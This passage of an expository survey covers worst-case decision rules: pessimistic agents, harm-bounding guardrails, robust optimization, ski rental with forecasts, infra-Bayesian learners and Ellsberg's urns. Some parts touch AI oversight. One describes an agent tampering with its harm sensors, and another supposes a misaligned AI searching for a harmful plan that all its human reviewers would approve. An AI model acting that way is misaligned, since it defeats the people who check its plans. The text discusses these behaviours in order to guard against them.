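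Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the chance that it asks for help tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. They note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments because one early mistake can be irreversible.

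### Events that have never happened

Their main safety result concerns an event $E$ that has not happened yet, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model $\mu$. The proof compares $\mu$ with an invented twin model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the twin's prior probability divided by $w(\mu)$.

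Before $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true model, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$. As long as the twin is in the set $M_\beta$, any action that causes $E$ has a guaranteed value of zero. The agent will therefore prefer an action that guarantees more, or ask the mentor if there isn't one. The twin can drop out of the set only if the true model's probability falls very low, which is unlikely because the true model generated the data. For example, the chance that the true model's posterior ever falls to a tenth of its prior is at most one in ten.

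The theorem assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list (realizability again). The twin must be on the list too, so some model there must have enough computing time and memory to recognise $E$. The theorem also assumes that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. It allows the mentor to cause $E$, so the designer has to trust the mentor.

The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, which is the main attraction of the result. But $\beta$ must be high enough, and how high depends on $E$. Suppose the true model has a prior of 0.01 and the twin is a thousand times less probable. To keep the chance of causing $E$ below 1%, the agent needs

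$$1-\beta \le 0.01\times0.001\times0.01 = 10^{-7},$$

so it must consider every model needed to cover 99.99999% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.5, the agent could use a value of $1-\beta$ fifty times as large. No amount of mentoring raises $c_E$, because the twin gains probability at the same rate as the truth.

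The proof also does not require $E$ to be bad. The first delivery by a new and better road also has a twin, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid that road until the mentor has tried it. Cohen and Hutter summarize this as "pessimists respect precedent". If the mentor causes the event and rewards continue, the data refute the twin and the protection ends. This is helpful for the new road, but less helpful if the mentor crossed a weak bridge that happened to hold once.

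### Bounding the chance of harm

Cohen later worked on a related design that uses the worst plausible model only to check actions, as a shield does. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A vote could go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the danger, but one eccentric member can block everything. The design therefore has to weigh each theory's warning against how plausible the theory is.

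For independent observations from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximises the product

$$P(\tau\mid D)\times P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau),$$

where $D$ is the data and $x$ the situation and proposed action. They prove that, after enough observations, the harm probability under $\tilde\tau$ is at least as high as the true one. The true theory needs a prior above zero, and no two theories may be the same distribution.

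Suppose three theories give an action a 1%, 10% and 90% chance of causing harm.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | |
| Posterior, early | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| Product, early | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| Posterior, later | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |
| Product, later | 0.0095 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

Early on, theory 3 has the largest product, so the estimate is 0.90, although the average over the three theories is only 0.077. Later, the estimate drops to 0.01. If theory 2 is true and the later data are misleading, this is a tenth of the real risk. The theorem allows this because it guarantees a safe estimate only after some unspecified number of observations.

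When an agent acts on what it has learned, its observations aren't independent, because earlier results affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones. They estimate the risk as the highest probability of harm under any theory they keep. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this estimate never falls below the true risk.

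Theory 3 has a share of 0.05 in the early posteriors. A guardrail with $\alpha=0.1$ drops it and uses an estimate of 0.10. But if the true theory had a prior of 0.25 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0125, so the guardrail has to keep theory 3 and use an estimate of 0.90.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The agent can see which of ten features each lever has, but not which features pay. At the start, all 1,024 possible sets of paying features are equally likely. A pull earns an average of one unit for each paying feature the lever has, with normally distributed noise. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the levers with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

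Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ close to zero blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With $\alpha$ close to one, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the chance of harm over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as cautious as the one with a low $\alpha$.

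The theorem gives no protection at the settings where the guardrail was useful. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above 0.001. In the experiment, even a guardrail given the true theory allowed frequent deaths when its limit was a 10% risk per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

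Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories could fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Cohen and Hutter's twins are theories of this kind. But it is sometimes useful to keep theories that the data cannot rule out. Suppose "harm" means actual harm in one theory and harm recorded by the sensors in another. As long as the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two theories. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both, so it can block the agent's first attempt to tamper with the sensors.

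### An ensemble of driving models

A computer can go through 1,024 theories, but nobody can compute exact posteriors for the neural networks that drive a car. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) instead trained an ensemble of networks, each on a random resample of the same recorded drives. Each network scores a planned path by how likely an expert driver would be to take it. The scores are mostly similar where the recorded drives make clear what an expert would do, and they tend to differ in unfamiliar scenes. The pessimistic planner picks the path whose lowest score from any network is highest.

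Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one simulated town and tested them on unusual turns, hills and roundabouts, none of which occurred in the training drives. Each success rate below comes from 40 to 70 runs, and a run counts as a success if the car reached its destination without crashing or breaking a traffic rule.

| How the planner combines scores | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
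|---|---|---|---|
| One network only | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Highest score | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Average of log scores | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Lowest score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The cautious planners did better than the single network. The gain didn't come just from having more networks, since the planner that used the highest score had them too. Averaging did about as well as using the worst case, and better on hills, but the differences between these two planners are small compared with the standard errors, which run from 6 to 14 points.

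The comparison is closer than it would be with ordinary averages, because the planner averaged the logarithms of the scores, which gives great weight to a single very low score. Suppose three networks score one path at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, and another path at 0.3 each. The ordinary average is higher for the first path, at 0.6 against 0.3. Averaging logarithms is equivalent to using the geometric mean, which is only 0.04 for the first path, so the planner picks the second path, as a worst-case planner would.

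These driving models date from 2020, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current cars perform. The roundabouts still illustrate a general limit of relying on the worst of several scores, which is that all the scores can be wrong in the same way. All the networks learned from a town without roundabouts, so they could make the same mistake, and the method still failed on more than half the runs. Disagreement between the networks was more useful as a warning, because it tended to be high a few seconds before a crash. Filos and colleagues therefore built a version that hands control to an expert when disagreement passes a threshold, and learns from what the expert does. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, though they acknowledge that it needs many and can forget what it learned earlier.

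### The worst distribution near the data

Distributionally robust optimization, the engineering name for maximin over expected values, doesn't need a list of models. Its uncertainty set can be a ball around the *empirical distribution* $\hat P$, which gives every outcome its frequency in the data. The ball contains every distribution within a distance $r$ of $\hat P$:

$$C=\{P : d(P,\hat P)\le r\}.$$

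A common choice for $d$ is the *Wasserstein distance*. If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it moves.

In the delivery robot's log, 95% of the probability is at 10 minutes and 5% is at 60, so the average crossing time is 12.5 minutes. A season in which the bridge is up on 15% of days moves 10% of the probability by 50 minutes, a distance of 5 minutes. Moving probability a total distance of $r$ minutes can raise the average by at most $r$, so the worst expected crossing time is $12.5+r$. The robot crosses if $r$ is below 12.5, which is the distance to a season in which the bridge is up on 30% of days.

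Suppose the bridge is gone, and a robot that tries to cross loses 600 minutes. The distribution that puts all its probability at 600 minutes is 587.5 minutes away from the log. With a radius of 5, the set includes distributions with some 600-minute days, but their probability is at most about 0.9%, so the robot still sets off for the bridge. A radius of 587.5 would include the missing bridge, but the robot would then take the road every day, whatever was in its log. A small ball protects against changed frequencies and rare bad days, but not against a world in which something new has become normal, and no radius helps with an event that the scale can't represent.

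Other common distances can exclude new outcomes entirely. Some *divergences*, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare the probability of each outcome under the two distributions, and are infinite if one distribution allows an outcome to which the other gives no probability. A ball around the data then contains only distributions that reweight the outcomes already in the log, so a 600-minute day can't occur at any radius.

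The radius can come from the amount of data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, review a standard result in which the radius shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$$

for $n$ observations of $d$ numbers each. With one number per observation, a hundred times as much data makes the radius ten times smaller. With ten numbers, it shrinks only by a factor of about 1.6, although later results show that a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is enough for linear models and some other problems. In all these cases the radius tends to zero as the data grow. As Li and colleagues point out, such a ball guards against overfitting, meaning conclusions drawn from accidents of the sample. It doesn't guard against a shift of any substantial size.

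To cover a shift, the designer has to know roughly how large it will be. Li and colleagues derive upper limits on a method's extra loss when the true distribution is at distance $D$ from the one that generated the data. For ordinary training, which minimises average loss on the data, the limit contains a term $L\times D$, where $L$ measures how quickly the loss can change with the outcome. For the robust method with radius $r$, this term falls to $L\times(D-r)$, or zero once $r$ exceeds $D$, but the limit also includes a penalty for caution that grows with $r$. If the shift is 5 and the radius is 3, the term falls from $5L$ to $2L$, and the penalty for a radius of 3 is added. Increasing the radius beyond 5 can only raise the limit.

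They also compare the ball with *robust satisficing*, in which the designer sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and the method limits how fast losses grow as conditions move away from the data. In their theory and simulations, the ball works better when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can work better when the designer knows the direction, for example that demand will rise, but badly underestimates the size.

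### Results under real shifts

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 22 methods on census and traffic data in which a model trained in one place or period has to make predictions in another. No method was reliably best. The ranking changed from one shift to the next, and the results of distributionally robust methods depended heavily on their settings. An August 2025 revision extended the study to 45 methods and 172 pairs of distributions, and robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the shape or radius of the uncertainty set.

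One explanation is that the worst distribution in the ball needn't resemble the new situation. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* criticizes researchers, in its accompanying slides, for choosing these sets mainly for mathematical convenience. Among 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, it traced 80% of the falls mainly to a change in how the recorded features relate to the outcome, rather than to a change in the mix of people or journeys. It suggests that missing variables are often responsible. Giving more weight to difficult cases in the old data can't supply a missing variable, because the model must still give the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features.

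This type of change also makes performance harder to predict. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared 19 methods and found that models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be more accurate in the new domain too. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when the mix of people changed, but the pattern was weak when the relationship between features and outcomes changed.

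Ordinary training can also hold up well because there are few options. A robot that uses the 5% from its log will still make the right choice if the true figure rises to 29%, since the bridge remains faster than the road. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary training tended to tolerate moderate shifts in experiments on problems with many constraints. It also proves a version of this result for problems with a finite number of possible solutions.

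Ordinary training still does much worse on some groups than it does overall. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares standard methods on five datasets, scoring each method both overall and on the group where it does worst. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, averaged 72.9 overall and 46.0 on the worst group. TabICL, a newer model pretrained on many tables, averaged 73.6 and 47.5, which still left a gap of more than 26 points. There is plenty of room for a method that improves results for the worst-off group, although reweighting the data often fails to do so.

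Liu and colleagues got a much larger gain by finding out what had changed. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well each person speaks English raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. However, their method for locating such changes needs data from the new place, which an agent doesn't have when it first arrives.

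## What does worst-case protection cost when the world turns out ordinary?

An agent that has just arrived somewhere new can't yet tell whether it needs to be cautious. If the place turns out to be ordinary, it didn't need the caution and may have lost something by it. The delivery robot that always goes by road loses 15 minutes every day the bridge is down. Computer scientists have calculated the loss from such caution most exactly for the ski-rental problem.

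### Renting or buying

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. With hindsight, the best choice is to buy on the first day if the season lasts at least 100 days, and to rent throughout if it is shorter. A firm faces the same problem when it chooses between renting cloud servers and buying its own.

Suppose the skier rents at first and buys on the morning of day $M$. The worst case is that the season ends that evening. The *competitive ratio* of a rule is the largest value, over all possible seasons, of its cost divided by the best cost in hindsight.

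| Day of purchase | Season ends on day | Cost | Best cost in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 199 | 100 | 1.99 |
| 200 | 200 | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

Without a forecast, a skier who buys on day 100 pays at most about twice the optimum, and no other fixed day has a lower worst-case ratio. A skier who picks the day at random, with suitable probabilities, can pay at most about 1.58 times the optimum on average.

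This result depends on scoring by ratios. A maximin agent that looked only at its total bill would buy on day 1, because it would never pay more than 100. An agent that minimised its worst regret would be indifferent between buying on any day from 1 to 100, since the worst regret is 99 for each.

### Trusting a forecast halfway

Now suppose the skier has a forecast of the season's length. A skier who trusts it completely buys on day 1 if the forecast is for 100 days or more, and otherwise never buys. This is optimal when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is for 60 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100, and this ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

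*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, gives a rule that uses the forecast but limits the damage if the forecast is wrong. The skier chooses a trust parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust. If the skis cost $b$, the skier buys on day $\lambda b$ after a forecast of a long season and on day $b/\lambda$ after a forecast of a short one.

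With $\lambda=0.5$, these are days 50 and 200. If the forecast correctly predicts a long season, the skier pays 49 in rent and 100 for the skis, for a total of 149, when the optimum is 100. If the season instead ends on day 50, the skier still pays 149, but the optimum is 50. If the forecast correctly predicts a short season, the skier rents throughout and pays the optimum.

The general bounds follow from the same two cases. After a forecast of a long season, the skier pays at most $b+\lambda b$. The optimum is $b$ if the forecast is right, but can be as low as $\lambda b$ if it is wrong. The two ratios are therefore at most

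$$1+\lambda \quad\text{with a correct forecast, and}\quad \frac{1+\lambda}{\lambda}=1+\frac1\lambda \quad\text{with any forecast.}$$

Researchers in this field call the first bound *consistency* and the second *robustness*.

| $\lambda$ | Buys on day, long forecast | Buys on day, short forecast | Limit if the forecast is right | Limit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
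| 0.25 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

When the skis are expensive, no rule without randomness can improve one of these limits without worsening the other. Randomness improves this tradeoff. With the worst ratio still at about 3, Kumar and colleagues' randomized rule limits the ratio after a correct forecast to 1.22, compared with 1.5 for the fixed rule.

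*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows that the fixed rule gives up some protection without saving any money. After a forecast of a short season, buying on day 100 instead of day 200 lowers the worst ratio from 2.99 to 1.99, and costs the same if the forecast is right. The general limits don't show this improvement because they describe only the least favourable forecast.

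They also improve the rule for forecasts just over 100 days. If the forecast is 105 days, a skier who plans to buy on day 106 pays 105 when the forecast is right and never more than 2.05 times the optimum. Both figures are better than those for buying on day 50. However, one extra day of skiing raises the bill from 105 to 205. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call such rules brittle because a small forecasting error can greatly increase the cost.

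Kumar and colleagues tested their rule on simulated seasons of 1 to 400 days, all equally likely. With $\lambda=0.5$, the rule did better on average than the best randomized rule without a forecast, even when the forecast's error had a standard deviation of 200 days. But three quarters of these seasons were long, which favours early buying. A skier who always bought on day 50, without using a forecast, would have had an average ratio of 1.50, also better than the randomized rule's 1.58. The simulation therefore overstates how much a very poor forecast helps.

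### How much trust to give

The skier has to choose $\lambda$ before finding out how wrong the forecast is. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, that adjusting trust along the way requires a sign of the error in time to act on it, and a separate proof that the adjusted rule still works.

A skier who knows how reliable the forecast is can calculate the best setting. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites an analysis by Benomar and Perchet that does this for a forecast with a fixed chance of being right. Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, let the level of trust vary with each forecast. Their forecaster gives a probability $v$ that the season will be long, and it is *calibrated*, meaning that seasons with a forecast of 90% turn out to be long 90% of the time.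 If the skier buys after $\lambda b$ days, the expected ratio is at most

$$v(1+\lambda)+(1-v)\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big),$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$.

At 80% confidence, this gives $\lambda=0.5$ and an expected ratio of at most 1.8. A skier who ignores the forecast and rents for 100 days has the same limit, because they spend the least possible in short seasons and twice the least possible in long ones. Below 80%, Shen and colleagues' skier also rents for 100 days, because doing so has the lower limit. Above 80%, the skier buys earlier, after 33 days at 90% confidence and after 10 days at 99%.

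Shen and colleagues tested the method on records from Citi Bike, New York's bicycle-sharing scheme, treating each ride as a choice between paying by the minute and buying a day pass. The method had the best average ratio of those they compared. The result doesn't show how the method would do in a new city, where the forecaster might no longer be calibrated. If its 90% forecasts were right only 60% of the time in a new setting, a skier who buys after 33 days could have an expected ratio as high as 2.4, while one who ignored the forecast would stay at or below 1.6.

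A skier can guard against this by allowing for some calibration error in the forecasts. With an allowance of 5 percentage points, the skier waits 40 days instead of 33 at 90% confidence, and the worst ratio after any forecast is about 5.6. With no allowance, the worst ratio has no limit. With an allowance of 33⅓ percentage points or more, the skier goes back to buying on day 100.

When the forecast is a full distribution over season lengths, the skier can use *tail risk* to set the level of caution. Angelopoulos and colleagues first fix the worst ratio the skier will accept. They then choose the rule that meets this limit and has the lowest average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

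The same measure works for the delivery robot. The bridge takes 22.5 minutes on average over the worst 20% of days in the robot's log, and 35 minutes over the worst 10%. A robot that minimizes its average time over the worst 20% therefore crosses the bridge, while one that minimizes it over the worst 10% takes the road. The calculation for the worst 10% is the same as maximin over expected values with a credal set in which the bridge may be raised up to ten times as often as in the log.

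A full distribution doesn't remove the trade-off. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that, for skis with price $b$, a rule whose extra cost is of order $\sqrt b$ when the distribution is right must risk an extra cost of order $b\log b$ when the distribution is wrong. If the skis cost 100, these are about 10 and 460, ignoring constant factors.

### A budget for things going wrong

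The skier faces only one unknown. Protecting a plan with many unknowns can mean giving up much more in ordinary conditions, because the worst case has all of them going wrong at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim addressed this in *The Price of Robustness* (2004) with a *budget of uncertainty*. The designer picks a number $\Gamma$, and the plan must work as long as no more than $\Gamma$ of the unknowns take their worst values.

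Suppose the delivery robot has 100 stops. Each takes 2 minutes on average but can take from 1 to 3. The robot needs 200 minutes on an average day and 300 in the worst case. With a budget of 30, it sets aside 230 minutes, enough for 30 stops to take 3 minutes while the others take 2.

The plan always works if the delays stay within the budget, and usually works even if they don't, because quick stops make up for slow ones. If the times at $n$ stops are independent and equally likely to be above or below average by any given amount, the chance of running over is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$.

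| Budget $\Gamma$ | Minutes set aside | Limit on the chance of running over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 61% |
| 20 | 220 | 14% |
| 30 | 230 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 240 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 300 | 0 |

The robot can therefore get almost all the protection for less than a third of the extra time. This saving depends mostly on the assumption that the delays are independent. If snow slows every stop by a minute, the round takes 300 minutes, and a budget of 30 or 40 is far too small. In an unfamiliar place, the designer may not know which delays share a cause, so the small probabilities in the table are least reliable there.

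### What the first infra-Bayesian learner paid

Aryal and colleagues measured how much a learning agent loses by being cautious. They describe their program as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. As a check, they ran it with an ordinary prior and no Knightian uncertainty, and its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

The main experiment uses a gambling machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world, the agent only has to learn which arm pays more often. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. The regret figures imply that the trap has a 1% chance of going off on each pull and that a run lasts 100 pulls.

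The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over the two kinds of world instead of assigning them probabilities. The table shows results for agents that always took the action they currently valued most.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
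| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent and the Bayesian with the right prior typically pulled it once before learning to avoid it. The Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulled it more than 60 times, because it treated the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. A Bayesian with the wrong prior that explored more, by acting on a model drawn at random from its posterior, did barely better, with a median regret of 595.2.

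In the mostly safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The worse arm behaves the same in both kinds of world, so pulling it gave the agent no evidence about the trap and no way to discover its mistake.

The agent therefore earned about 39 less than a Bayesian with a 1% prior on the risky world when the world was a typical safe one, and 600 more when it was a typical risky one. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the probability $p$ of a risky world. The higher-reward arm yields $0.7-10p$ per pull on average and the other yields 0.3, so the higher-reward arm is the better choice only if $p$ is below 4%. The prior of 1% was badly wrong and fell below this threshold. A Bayesian with a prior of 10% would have started out cautious too, although 10% is also far from the true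 99%.

The comparison also omits a Bayesian agent whose prior is too pessimistic. In a mostly safe world, an agent that started out 99% sure of danger would probably stay on the worse arm too, and for the same reason would never find out that the world was safe. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, might suggest. The worst-case agent avoided a disaster caused by an overconfident prior, but it gave up roughly as much reward as a Bayesian agent with an overcautious prior would have.

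In a second experiment, the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change on every pull, and an opponent might control them. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination, such as 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second. Those agents could choose the wrong arm, so their worst-case regret was higher. But, as Aryal and colleagues note, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, and so make the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

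The infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing the second arm no matter how long the first pays more often. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an opponent could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent switched. If there is no opponent and the first arm pays at a rate of 0.7 and the second at 0.4, the agent gets on average 300 fewer payouts over 1,000 pulls than it would by always choosing the first.

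They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled two boxes. In their version, a transparent box holds \$1, and an opaque box holds \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $q$, taking only the opaque box earns $10q$ dollars on average and taking both earns $1+10(1-q)$. Taking one box is better when $q$ is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. It did so because it compared whole policies, including their effect on the prediction. Pessimism contributed little, since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

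The program handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes, a small number of hypotheses and no lasting effects from one choice to the next. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time. They leave multi-step decisions, continuous states and neural networks to future work.

### When no plan survives the worst case

The agents discussed so far always had a tolerable option, such as the road or the less generous arm. In AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the worst case may leave no acceptable option, so some researchers object to many worst-case assumptions. No learner can predict well in every conceivable world, and it may be impossible to make a language model resist every possible attack while keeping it accurate on normal inputs.

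Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "solving" the worst case. One is finding the maximin action, which can be easy, sometimes easier than calculating an average, because one terrible scenario may be enough to identify it. The other is finding an action that is good enough in the worst case, which is always at least as hard as finding one that is good enough on average, since an average can't be lower than the worst outcome. The maximin action won't be good enough in this second sense if every action has a terrible worst case.

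The worst-case assumption is most justified when something is searching for the agent's weak points. If a misaligned AI proposes plans to ten human reviewers, it may search until it finds a harmful one that all ten would approve, so the rarity of such plans offers little protection. Training is different if nothing in the process is searching for harmful results. If half of the systems that training could produce were safe and each were equally likely, the chance of getting a safe one would be one half, and it would be a mistake to treat it as zero.

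Cryptographers give another reason for assuming the worst. They design codes as if an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper. A code that works under this assumption also works in easier conditions, so the designers don't have to estimate how common eavesdroppers are. If no such code exists, they can learn from the failed attempt which extra protection the users need.

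Critics reply that this works only if the problem remains solvable. They expect many methods that have worked in experiments to keep working as AI systems improve, and would rather start with those. A compromise is to make a few statistical assumptions and take the worst case over everything else, as the learners of partial laws do. This can also fail if those assumptions are unrealistic.

Researchers can defend working on the harder problem without expecting to solve it completely. Trying to make a model withstand every attack can reveal which defences fail and why, even if the final system withstands only some attacks. An agent can also sometimes meet the weaker goal of guaranteeing low regret in every world. For example, the skier who buys skis on day 100 is guaranteed to pay less than twice the optimum without knowing anything about the season.

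## Is it rational to choose by the worst case?

The skier's guarantee doesn't settle whether a rational agent should choose by guarantees. Decision theorists have changed their minds about this. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) recalls that maximin and its variants prevailed from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until theorists noticed how often these rules recommended unacceptable choices. Expected utility then became the dominant view. Daniel Ellsberg reopened the question in 1961 with his urn examples, which gave critics of expected utility a pattern of choice that looks sensible but that no single distribution can explain.

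### Ellsberg's urns and the sure-thing principle

Many people would rather bet on an urn known to be half black than on one whose proportions are unknown, whichever colour wins. This preference breaks the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility. According to the principle, states in which two actions have the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them.

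Hill sets out what each bet pays, depending on the colour of the ball drawn from each urn.

| Bet | Both black | Known black, unknown white | Known white, unknown black | Both white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, known urn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, unknown urn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White, known urn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White, unknown urn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two bets on black pay the same when both balls have the same colour, so under the principle only the two middle columns matter. In those columns, a bet on black from either urn pays the same as a bet on white from the other urn. Someone who follows the principle and prefers the known urn for black must therefore prefer the unknown urn for white, but Ellsberg's choosers prefer the known urn for both colours.

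A follower of Savage concludes that they are making a mistake. The reply is that applying the principle discards something the agent knows. A bet on black from the known urn wins in the first two columns. The agent doesn't know the probability of either column, but it knows that the two probabilities add up to one half. If it strikes out the first column because both bets pay there, it can no longer use this fact.

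However, Hill reports that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two. Maximin can't explain why an agent would prefer the unknown urn whichever colour wins, because the lowest probability of each colour would have to be above one tenth, and ten such probabilities add up to more than 1.

### Which axiom the worst-case agent gives up

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which axioms lead to maximin over a set of distributions. They kept several familiar axioms, under which the agent can compare any two actions, has transitive and continuous preferences, and never ranks an action lower for having better results in every state. They weakened *independence*. If an agent prefers action $f$ to action $g$, independence requires it also to prefer a coin toss between $f$ and any third action $h$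 to a coin toss between $g$ and $h$.

An agent with a credal set can violate this. If its range for black in the unknown urn is again 0.3 to 0.7, it prefers a sure 0.4 to a bet that pays 1 on black. Now suppose a fair coin toss will decide whether the agent gets the option it picks or a bet on white from the same urn. If it picks the bet on black, it has an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, so that choice is worth 0.5. If it picks the sure 0.4, the worst expected value is half of 0.4 plus half of 0.3, or 0.35. The agent now prefers the bet on black, because the bets on black and white hedge each other.

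Mixing with $h$ provides no hedge if $h$ pays the same in every state. If tails always paid 0.8, for example, the two options would be worth 0.55 and 0.6, so their original order would be preserved. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the action mixed in is constant, a condition they call *certainty-independence*. They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, under which an agent that is indifferent between two actions likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

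The worst case comes out of these axioms in a few steps. The familiar axioms let us give each action $f$ a value $V(f)$, the sure amount that the agent finds equally good. By certainty-independence, mixing an action with a sure amount $c$ changes this value in a straight line:

$$V\big(\tfrac12 f+\tfrac12 c\big)=\tfrac12V(f)+\tfrac12c.$$

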